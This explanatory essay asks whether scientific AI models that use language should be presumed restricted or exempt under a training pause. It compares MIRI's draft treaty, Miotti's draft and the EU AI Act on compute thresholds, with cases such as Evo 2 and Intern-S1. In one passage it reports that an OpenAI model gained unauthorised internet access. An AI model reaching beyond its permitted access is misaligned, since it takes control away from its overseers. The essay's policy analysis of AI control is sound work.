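# Should scientific AI models that use language be restricted or exempt by default during a training pause?

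## Scientific models that use language, and why a pause needs a default for them

A training pause, or moratorium, is a binding halt or cap on training AI models above a stated level of computation or capability. Its advocates mostly fear artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work, and want to stop developers from building it before anyone knows how to control it. No global pause is in force. A government that joined one would soon encounter scientific models that handle molecules, genomes or crystals and also read or write ordinary language. These are harder to classify than a weather model, which is plainly narrow, or a chatbot, which is plainly general. Officials would have to either restrict or exempt them until the classification was settled.

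### What a pause would forbid

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals for a pause. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. States would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspect those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, also counts as training, with a tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP for models older than the treaty.

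A bill before the United States Congress sets a higher threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place.

The advocates worry about general capability, meaning competence across many unrelated tasks, including reasoning, programming and planning, and they use computation as a proxy for it. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The amount of computation can at least be calculated in advance.

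A narrow model performs competently only on a limited set of related tasks, and the same advocates want to leave such models alone. This is partly because a system that can only forecast rain or fold proteins is not going to outmanoeuvre a government, so stopping it would not reduce the threat they describe. They also want to limit how much a pause disrupts other work. Scher and colleagues aim to restrict research as narrowly as possible, so that developers can still build "safe and beneficial narrow AI models", and the MIRI Technical Governance Team's summary of the draft hopes for only a negligible effect on fields outside AI. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders, who sponsors the Senate version of the American bill, also grants that AI has value for research and healthcare.

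The usual way to exempt something is a carve-out, which permits a class of activity that the pause would otherwise forbid. Scher and colleagues name self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. Carve-outs work well when officials can tell what belongs in the class, but this gets harder with scientific models as the models use more language.

### From genome models to general ones

Scientific models fall along a range, and four steps are enough to describe it.

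Models trained only on domain data are at one end of the range. The best-known example in biology is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025 with academic partners and the chipmaker Nvidia. It was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. It outputs more DNA, or a score for how plausible a given sequence is, which geneticists use to estimate whether a mutation is harmful. Its developers did not start from a base model (an already trained model, usually a general language model, that is then trained further), and it can't understand or write English. Weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast are also in this group.

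Evo 2 also shows that training computation is a poor way to separate narrow models from general ones. Its 40-billion-parameter version took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per unit of data. That is about double the cap in the MIRI draft, so even a model that uses no human language could need an exemption. Its training method doesn't settle whether it is narrow or general either, because Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as language models learn from text. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) call this self-supervised method perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose AI, but they acknowledge in a footnote that developers build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks.

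The next group is domain models that accept text prompts. ProteinDT, from Shengchao Liu and colleagues, takes a written description of a protein and outputs a matching amino-acid sequence. Its developers trained it on about 441,000 pairs of proteins and written descriptions from a curated database. Its two modest base models are SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, and ProtBERT, a protein model. ProteinDT outputs only protein sequences, so it cannot hold a conversation.

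Other scientific models start as general language models. Developers often adapt them through continued pretraining, which is further large-scale training of a base model on new data, such as scientific text and sequences. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 this way in 2025. It combined Qwen3, Alibaba's general language model, with a separate image model, then trained the combination on about five trillion tokens (word-sized or smaller pieces of data), more than half of them from scientific domains. Intern-S1 can work with molecular formulas, protein sequences and seismic signals. It can also chat, reason through mathematics and do most of what people expect of a general assistant.

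Google took a lighter approach with TxGemma, which it released the same year for drug development. It fine-tuned Gemma 2, a general open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on about seven million examples from 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic or will cross into the brain. One version returns little more than an answer to each question. Another can discuss its predictions in conversation, because Google included general instruction data in its training.

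General models sold for science with little change are at the far end of the range. Jones Day's *AI Meets The Lab* (2026), a law firm's survey of the market, lists OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind among the launches of 2026 and mentions Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences as an earlier one. When it launched in 2025, Claude for Life Sciences consisted of Anthropic's ordinary Claude models plus connections to laboratory software and literature databases. The product is in effect the base model, so it was trained on the same broad mix of text and code as any Claude model and can output whatever Claude can.

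### Why the middle steps resist sorting

"Hybrid model" is short for a language-coupled scientific model, meaning one trained on both human language and scientific data such as molecules, proteins, genomes or crystals. Read literally, this definition also covers a general chatbot whose web training data included some protein sequences, but this isn't a problem because the chatbot is clearly general. Models like ProteinDT, Intern-S1 and TxGemma are harder to classify.

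Adding language to a scientific model lets a chemist state a goal in a sentence instead of writing code, and lets the model draw on what papers report about a compound as well as on its structure. The more of this a model does, the more it must be able to follow unfamiliar instructions, reason over text and plan several steps ahead, which are the abilities a pause is meant to hold back. ProteinDT suggests that a model may be able to offer the benefits without much of these abilities, since its text component is tiny by current standards. However, "accepts text prompts" covers very different models. ChatNT, an InstaDeep model that answers questions in English about DNA, RNA and proteins, is on the same step as ProteinDT but has a much better claim to being general, because it gets its language from Vicuna-7B, a general chat model.

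Intern-S1 was trained on scientific and other data in the same run. Nearly half of the added data was not scientific, which is normal practice because a model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills. A regulator could not permit the scientific part of that run and forbid the rest, because the run produced a single set of parameters from both.

Wang and colleagues class a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it for a prediction task, because it still relies on the broad internal representation that its original training produced. By that rule, TxGemma and Intern-S1 are both general-purpose. The rule is simple, and it may well be right for most regulation.

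A pause regulates training, though, so what the new training adds also matters. Gemma 2 was already general, and anyone could download it, before Google's drug researchers used it to build TxGemma. Forbidding TxGemma would therefore have removed no general capability from the world. Scher and colleagues also have to deal with models that already exist. They count between 50 and 100 above their cap as of mid-2025, accept that nobody can stop people from using the openly released ones, and settle for blocking large modifications. So "is this model general?" can refer to what the finished model can do or to what the new training added, and for a hybrid model the answers may differ.

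### What a default decides

A default, or presumption, is the treatment a model gets when nothing has been proved about it either way. There are two candidates.

- **Presumed restricted:** a hybrid model may not be trained until it is shown to be narrow.
- **Presumed exempt:** a hybrid model may be trained until it is shown to be general.

Both defaults apply only to training that the pause would otherwise forbid, and both can be overturned by evidence. They differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. The developer bears it if hybrid models are presumed restricted, and the regulator bears it if they are presumed exempt. The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to overturn the default, is a separate matter, and a lenient standard can make a harsh default much milder.

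Suppose twelve laboratories each apply to train a hybrid model above the cap. The evidence shows that three of the models would be narrow and two would be general, but for the other seven it is missing or conflicting. Three laboratories go ahead under a presumption of restriction and ten under a presumption of exemption, because the default determines only the seven unclear cases.

There are reasons to expect many such cases. The decision has to come before training, when there is no finished model to test, and Scher and colleagues' remark about prediction applies equally to hybrid models. Testing afterwards is only a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators can test a task-specific system by comparing its outputs with known answers they have held back, whereas a general-purpose model has no such clear target. A model is narrow only if it can do little outside its task,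 and a good score on toxicity prediction does not show that. Applicants may also know little about the model they start from, since, as Wang and colleagues note, a team can fine-tune a model without knowing how its builders made it.

The default also affects how companies behave. If hybrid models are exempt unless somebody proves them general, a company that wants to train a general model has a reason to add some chemistry and call the result scientific. This kind of relabelling is the main worry about a permissive default. Under a strict default, the main worry is that useful research will stop because nobody knows how to prove that a hybrid model is not general.

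### Where the debate stands

As of December 2026, the closest thing to a binding pause is the pair of American bills that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says they are unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes in January.

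Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. Both companies took these steps voluntarily and can reverse them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

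Scholars of a pause have mostly worked on other questions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for example, asks when such limits should end, which he thinks earlier authors neglected because they focused on the restrictions themselves. Nobody appears to have argued in print for which default a pause should adopt for hybrid models specifically. The case for each default has to be reconstructed from writing on narrow AI, general-purpose AI and precaution in general, and few of those authors had a model like Intern-S1 in mind.

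## What draft treaties and the EU AI Act already presume

Rules on AI training set a default for unclear cases even if their drafters never discuss one. If a treaty bans training above a threshold and lets officials grant exceptions, a model whose status is unclear stays banned until officials grant it an exception. Three draft treaties and the European Union's AI Act set defaults in this way. None of them mentions models like Intern-S1, so we have to infer their defaults for hybrid models from clauses whose drafters may not have had such models in mind.

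### Strict on training, lenient on research

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues contains both defaults. Article IV restricts large training runs unless officials approve them, while Article VIII allows scientific research unless it falls into a forbidden category.

Article IV works like a licensing system for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run starts, the host state must give the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. The run cannot start until on-site inspectors representing the United States and China approve it in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body can also halt an approved run if the model begins to show worrying abilities.

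The inspectors must also check that the run uses only techniques on an approved whitelist. Scher and colleagues would have them treat a novel method in a run of this size as evidence of forbidden research. Evo 2's developers built it on a new architecture, StripedHyena 2, because standard designs need far more computation on long stretches of DNA. A genomics team with a new design would therefore have to get both the design whitelisted and the run approved, however narrow its model was.

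Under Article II, the coalition presumes that a developer who breaks the Article IV limits without authorisation is trying to create artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This presumption would apply to a university that trained an unapproved genome model the size of Evo 2, even though it would be implausible in that case. The clause is probably there so that the coalition never has to prove what a developer intended.

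The clause offers no way to rebut the assumption. A government could still contest an accusation through the dispute procedure in Article XI, which gives it five days to answer an inquiry, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The answer could matter a great deal, because other states may respond with measures ranging from sanctions and visa bans to, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

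Officials can reverse the default for a whole class of training through Article IV(4), the carve-out clause. It covers safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Technical Body's Director-General considers safe, though the United States or China can veto any carve-out. A carve-out can allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, a carve-out for protein models could move a mid-sized protein model from presumed restricted to presumed exempt.

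Article VIII, by contrast, restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Application-specific work that does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" is "permitted and encouraged", and the examples include drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Researchers do not have to apply for permission to do such work, but a Research Controls division interprets the boundary between restricted and permitted research and can change it.

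Article VIII gives the developer of a hybrid model less than it seems to. It does not lift the limits in Article IV, so the treaty could encourage a drug-discovery team's research but still forbid its training run. The encouragement helps with small models, laboratory work and new uses of existing models. It also depends on the work not advancing general cognitive capabilities. People would dispute whether a model like Intern-S1 meets that condition, and Article VIII leaves open who would have to show that it does.

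Article IX comes closer to a direct answer with its suggestion to place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. One of its examples is an organisation whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research", which describes a laboratory building hybrid models fairly well. The auditors would be watching research that the agreement still allowed, so Scher and colleagues seem willing to let some unclear research continue under observation. They provide nothing similar for training above the caps.

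MIRI's own summary suggests that the organisation wants the exceptions read narrowly. It describes them as being for "narrow safety or medical purposes" and lists scientific discovery among the "narrow applications" that Article VIII permits. The word "narrow" does not appear in Article IV(4), which requires only that the Director-General consider the activity safe. If officials followed the summary, they would also ask how general a hybrid model was, so a medical purpose alone would not be enough for approval.

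### How the treaty drafts differ

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI draft, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits on computation and the same assumption about motive, but it treats unclear cases differently.

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory may go ahead if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can weaken this default by giving notice to extend the period, as often as it likes, and a government's only remedy is to appeal against excessive delay. Still, the agency has to act to stop a run, whereas under the later draft two governments have to act to allow one.

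The earlier draft requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member Executive Council to grant a carve-out. The Council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states, so a carve-out for materials science would need ten votes if every member took part. The later draft lets the Technical Body grant one without a vote, as long as neither the United States nor China objects. This probably makes a carve-out easier to get for an uncontroversial application and harder for one that either country distrusts.

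The later draft also restricts less research. The earlier Article VIII has no clause that permits or encourages application-specific work. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capability or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A chemist who found a more efficient way to train a hybrid model could easily have violated it by accident. Scher and colleagues limited the restriction on training methods to research that makes significant progress towards superintelligence or dramatically reduces the computation needed, and they added the list of encouraged sciences.

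The later draft restricts scientific research less and mid-sized training runs more. Both changes affect hybrid models, but the tighter limits on training runs are likely to matter more to a developer who wants to train one from scratch.

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, published a much shorter draft two years before either of these. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but its articles contain no exemption for science, medicine or anything else. States would prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit, as well as developing them. Even a hospital that only wanted to interpret mutations could not legally keep Evo 2.

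Below its compute cap, Miotti's draft treaty has a regulated band that begins at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of where MIRI's begins. Developers in this band "must show" that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The burden of proof is on the developer, but it concerns good practice, and a model's narrowness makes no difference. A separate clause bans human-level AI at any amount of computation and defines it partly as AI that is not confined to a specific domain. Narrowness therefore protects a scientific model from that ban, but not from the compute cap. States may add rules based on the domain where an AI system operates, but these can only add to the treaty's limits, so states could not use them to exempt a scientific model.

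The voluntary company pauses of 2026 provide less guidance, because Anthropic and OpenAI were each choosing among their own models and already had some idea of what those models could do. A government would have to write a rule for models it had never seen, from laboratories that might want to mislead it.

### The European test for a general model

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. It does not pause or limit training, but it requires the provider of a general-purpose model (the company or institution that develops it and puts it on the European market) to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the Commission wrongly classifies a scientific model as general, the provider has more paperwork, whereas the same mistake under a pause might mean the model is never built. Still, the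 Act has forced officials to write a usable test for whether a model is general, which the treaty drafters mostly avoided doing.

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It gives no numbers. Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, suggests that a model counts if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. On its own, that test would include Evo 2, although the model processes only DNA.

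In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, suggested a more precise test in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A model would be presumed general-purpose if it could generate text or images and took more than 10²² FLOP to train. Models below that threshold would be presumed not to be general-purpose. Evidence to the contrary could overturn either presumption. Of these texts, the consultation comes closest to stating a default in the sense used here, and it would presume that a large hybrid model that writes text is general-purpose.

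The Office also indicated that the characteristics of a model's training data might count as evidence. It considered benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, too immature to classify models reliably, though they could help in some cases. One of its examples was a model trained only on computer code, using 10²³ FLOP. The provider could rebut the presumption because the model would only be competent at coding. The developer of a chemistry model could have made a similar argument if the training set contained only molecules and short descriptions of them.

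The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced this proposal in July. They raised the threshold tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, and the model must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields expected fewer models to qualify as a result. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites an example from the final text in which training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the consultation's threshold but below the final one.

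The Commission raised the threshold partly because of research models. It explains in a footnote that several of the smaller models it had used as reference points came from universities and non-profits, which had trained them purely for research. It decided that such models did not represent what the Act should cover. Raising the threshold for all models protects small scientific ones without requiring a decision about whether each is narrow. The same approach would be much riskier in a pause, because a higher threshold would also exempt small general models.

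The final guidelines also drop the code-only example. They count code as text, and their list of narrow models includes nothing similar to the old example. The Commission gives no reason. By mid-2025 it was hard to argue that coding was a narrow skill, and a similar doubt could arise about chemistry if a model had to reason through a synthesis.

The wording also changed, from a "rebuttable presumption" in the consultation to an "indicative" threshold in the final version, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the two. The new threshold is only a strong hint and, unlike a presumption, doesn't settle who loses when the evidence is missing. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will only "exceptionally"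 exempt a model that meets the criterion, so a large model that writes text still begins at a disadvantage.

In practice the provider first checks its own model against the criterion, and if it concludes that the model is narrow, it does not need anyone's permission. The Commission can disagree later, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. A developer unsure how its model would be classified can therefore train and release it first, at its own risk. The MIRI draft does not allow this for any run above 10²² FLOP.

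### Why language output counts against a model

The Commission chose language because models trained to generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission argues that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. This reasoning also applies to hybrid models, even if the Commission did not have them in mind, and it implies that adding language is what makes a scientific model suspect.

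The Commission's criterion counts a model's ability to produce language, but not its ability to read it. ProteinDT would therefore not meet the criterion at any size, whereas ChatNT, which answers in English, would meet it if its training were large enough. Officials can easily check this distinction, and it fits the intuition that a model that can only answer in proteins will struggle to do anything else. The criterion could miss a model that reasons well but has a restricted output, though the Commission allows a model that fails the criterion to count as general-purpose if it turns out to be general.

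The best-known exception is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP specifically to transcribe speech. It meets the criterion because it generates text and its training compute is ten times the threshold. But the Commission considers it "not actually a general-purpose AI model" if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. In another example, the Commission treats a music generator the same way, even though it accepts text prompts and can sing lyrics. A model of the weather or another physical system doesn't meet the criterion in the first place, because it produces no language.

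The music generator is probably the best guide to hybrid models, because it combines written instructions with output from a specialised domain. A large model that took written instructions and produced a crystal structure with a one-line label would have a good claim to the same treatment. But in each example the Commission supposes that the model is narrow, without explaining how a provider would establish this. A transcription model's narrowness is fairly obvious from its design, since its words are supposed to come from the recording. It is harder to establish for a model that explains why a compound is toxic, because that model generates its own wording.

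TxGemma would not get a separate assessment from Gemma 2, the general model it is built on. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model. Google made both models, so specialising Gemma 2 for drug development would not take the result out of the general-purpose category.

### The exclusion for science and the rebuttal at 10²⁵

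The Act also leans towards exemption by default. Article 2(6) excludes AI models specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Because the test is purpose, a fairly general model could still qualify. The "sole purpose" requirement is hard to satisfy, however, once a developer releases a model that people can also use as an ordinary assistant. The article also does not specify how far a drug company's commercial research counts.

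The definition in Article 3(63) contains a related exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exception makes sense in a law about products, but it would defeat a training pause, because training nearly always happens before a model reaches the market. A treaty that copied it would exempt almost every training run, including those the treaty was most meant to stop.

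For the largest models, the Act is much closer to a presumption of restriction. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, which makes it a model "with systemic risk". Its provider has further duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. Because companies plan their computing use in advance, they may have to give notice before training begins.

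Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model is an exception. The Commission places the burden on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission invites forecasts of benchmark results, which a company can make before the model exists, and details such as the architecture, the data and the types of input and output. A provider cannot succeed by pointing to added safety measures, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The provider's duties continue while it makes its case. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

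A scientific developer could use this procedure to argue that a very large hybrid model is well short of the most advanced systems. That argument would be easier to win than arguing that the model is narrow, because even a general model can meet Article 52's test if its capabilities are mediocre.

### Intern-S1 under both regimes

Intern-S1 shows how far apart the two approaches can be. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token applies here too, but Intern-S1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters work on each token, about 28 billion out of 241 billion. The AI Office specifies that the calculation should use the active ones. With five trillion tokens of continued pretraining, this gives

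6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The true total is a little higher, because the developers added a stage of reinforcement learning afterwards.

If Intern-S1 had been trained from scratch, the run would fall just under the MIRI draft's main cap and could go ahead with American and Chinese approval. But Intern-S1 started from Qwen3, and the draft counts any training on a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has a tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP. A team that repeated the run under the agreement would use more than eight times that much compute.

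This makes more sense once the base model's training is counted. Alibaba trained that version of Qwen3, which has 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. That took roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times the main cap, so nobody could legally create the Intern-S1 team's base model under the agreement. A new model trained with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP would be much weaker, so it is reasonable for MIRI to treat it more leniently. The burden falls on scientists who adapt existing general models because they cannot afford to train new ones.

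The carve-out in Article IV(4) may not cover hybrid models such as Intern-S1. It mentions runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not the post-training limit. On a strict reading, the Technical Body can excuse a new genome model of any size but not Intern-S1. On a looser reading, it can excuse Intern-S1 too, because the draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, and Intern-S1's 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP falls in the lower range. The omission may well be an oversight, since the draft's numbers are admitted guesses. Anyone who wants the treaty to accommodate hybrid models would need to correct it, because so many of them begin as somebody else's general model.

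Intern-S1 is a general-purpose model, and European officials would have little trouble classifying it as one. It writes text, and its training used far more than 10²³ FLOP. It was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data, but its developers' paper, *Intern-S1* (2025), also claims "top-tier general reasoning ability among open-source models." That claim would make it very difficult to argue that the model is narrow or that its sole purpose is science.

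The MIRI draft forbids Intern-S1's scientific training outright, but under the EU AI Act that training would probably create no new duties for the laboratory that did it. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the guidelines that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Intern-S1's scientific training used about 18 per cent. The combined total, around 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is also too low for the presumption of systemic risk.

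The difference arises because the one-third rule measures a modification relative to its base model. A larger base model allows a larger modification, so a laboratory could add up to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Qwen3, 16 times MIRI's limit, without becoming a provider. The rule suits the Commission's aim of sparing small companies from documenting a model they did not build, but in a pause it would permit the most additional training on the models that were already the most powerful.

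Newer methods could make it harder to distinguish adapting a model from building one. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a later model in the same series, includes an experiment in which the developers froze the main network, which they call "the general model", and added scientific knowledge through a separate component called a Memory Decoder. Because the main network's parameters don't change, a developer could argue that training the added component is a new run, with a cap ten times higher than the one for post-training. An inspector could reply that the two parts work as one system, and the MIRI definitions could support either argument.

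The opposite happens with genome and protein models. Evo 2 is over MIRI's main cap, and so is ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024 and trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither can write a sentence, so the Commission's criterion would leave both outside the general-purpose category. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train either without an exemption.

At the other extreme, neither default would have stopped TxGemma. Its largest version has 27 billion parameters, and Google trained it on seven million examples. A single pass through them would reach the post-training limit only if they averaged almost 90,000 tokens each, and most were far shorter.

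| Model | Computation in the new training | MIRI draft | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | banned without a carve-out | not general-purpose |
| ESM3 | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | banned without a carve-out | not general-purpose |
| Intern-S1 | about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | banned as post-training; carve-out uncertain | general-purpose, but too small a modification to create new duties |
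| TxGemma, largest version | below 10²³ FLOP | allowed, with approval if above 10²² FLOP | general-purpose, as part of Gemma 2 |

A pause based only on MIRI's caps would stop the genome and protein models, which nobody thinks are general. One based only on the Commission's language criterion would exempt those models at any size and focus on the hybrid models, whose classification is in doubt.

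## The case for presuming these models restricted

Most of the material for this case comes from MIRI's researchers and from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They write about superintelligence or about AI training in general, so it takes some inference to apply their premises to a chemistry model that reads English. Put together, the argument would run like this:

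1. If officials wrongly allow a general model, they may never be able to undo the mistake. If they wrongly delay a scientific model, its developer can still train it later.
2. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.
3. States that distrust each other can verify a simple rule more easily than a judgement about what a model is for.
4. The developer has the data, the code and the test results, so it can show that a model is narrow more cheaply than an inspector can show that it is general.

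The effects of a training run may be hard to predict or reverse, which is a reason to stop a run when in doubt. The developer should have to resolve that doubt because it has better access to the evidence needed to verify what the model can do.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants governments to prevent companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. In a note to the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he recommends a precautionary principle for deciding where to stop. He thinks it is dangerous to build a system first and assess it afterwards, because a capability is very hard to withdraw once it has spread. Even before release, a developer that has spent a fortune on a system will want to use it, and other people may leak or steal it.

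Scher and colleagues add the practical argument that while no dangerous model exists, a pause can concentrate on large training runs. Once one exists, governments also have to control who runs it and for what, which requires more invasive monitoring. MIRI also argues that a single reckless project could cancel out the caution of every country that had stopped.

This premise applies to hybrid models only by inference, and it is weaker for them because a repeat of Intern-S1 would not be a superintelligence. A more plausible mistake is that officials exempt a run that produces a stronger general model than any available before, and the team publishes its parameters, as Intern-S1's developers did. Anyone could then build on the model, and officials could not recover the copies even if they later reversed their decision. If officials instead delayed a protein model by mistake, its developers could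 still use the protein data five years later.

Delay also causes deaths, though. If a model would have helped chemists find a drug two years sooner, the patients who die in those two years are an irreversible loss too. The delay could be much longer, since Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades.

Pause advocates would reply that the harms differ enormously in scale. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. They consider even a 10 per cent risk unacceptable and admit that their agreement gives up some beneficial AI to avoid it. Existing models would remain available. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that "Tool AI" (AI that people can use without handing over control) would still be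 an enormous industry under a computation cap.

This is a good reply in defence of a pause as a whole, but a weaker one in defence of this default. The 10 per cent is the risk of continuing to develop AI until it surpasses people at everything. The relevant figure here is the risk added by exempting the unclear hybrid models, which none of these authors estimates.

### When precaution forbids everything

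The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that regulators should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. Its best-known critic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle are paralysing, because every option carries some risk, including regulation. For example, a strict drug regulator protects patients from badly tested medicines but also delays their access to good ones. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, the regulator can neither approve a drug nor withhold it.

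A pause faces the same criticism, because it carries risks of its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry. Enforcing it could also lead to military strikes. A government that applied strong precaution literally could not train a hybrid model, forbid one, or join the pause.

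The best response is to give up the strong version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts extra precaution against catastrophes, especially when nobody can put a probability on them, as long as regulators also count the costs and dangers of the precautions. Aguirre and MIRI need little more than this to defend a pause on the largest general models. To defend restricting hybrid models too, they would have to show that exempting unclear cases makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely. That claim is probably the weakest point in the case, though it is easier to defend for a hybrid model built on a powerful general model than for one trained from scratch on molecules and captions.

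### Prediction and the safety margin

Scher and colleagues want conservative limits because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is but knows it is getting closer, so braking early is sensible.

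*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) comes closer to stating a default. It considers which models AI chips should be allowed to run during a halt. An allowlist would permit only approved models, while a blocklist would permit everything except banned ones. Scher thinks an allowlist suits the situation better, because it is hard to rule out that a given model could carry out forbidden AI research.

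An allowlist restricts models by default. Scher is writing about running finished models, so applying his reasoning to training hybrid models is another inference. It is fairly modest, because a model that doesn't exist yet is even harder to assess than a finished one.

A sceptic could reply that the computation cap already allows for this uncertainty. Scher and colleagues set their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, and they left room for algorithms to improve. So by their reckoning, a new model below the cap is probably safe whatever its training data. Restricting it further because it uses language would count the same uncertainty twice.

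The margin may not last, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, better algorithms would use up a tenfold margin in

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

A single invention can also use up much of it at once. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought a sevenfold saving. In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, Aguirre accepts that computation limits won't work forever, and expects it will be hard to use them to distinguish Tool AI development from work that might lead to AGI.

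The MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms, which should slow this erosion. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If he is right, the margin could last much longer than two years.

The sceptic seems right about new models below the cap. The cap provides no margin for larger new models, because an exemption lets the developer exceed it, or for large modifications to older models, many of which already exceed it. The unpredictability argument therefore supports restricting a successor to Intern-S1 much more strongly than restricting a small model like ProteinDT.

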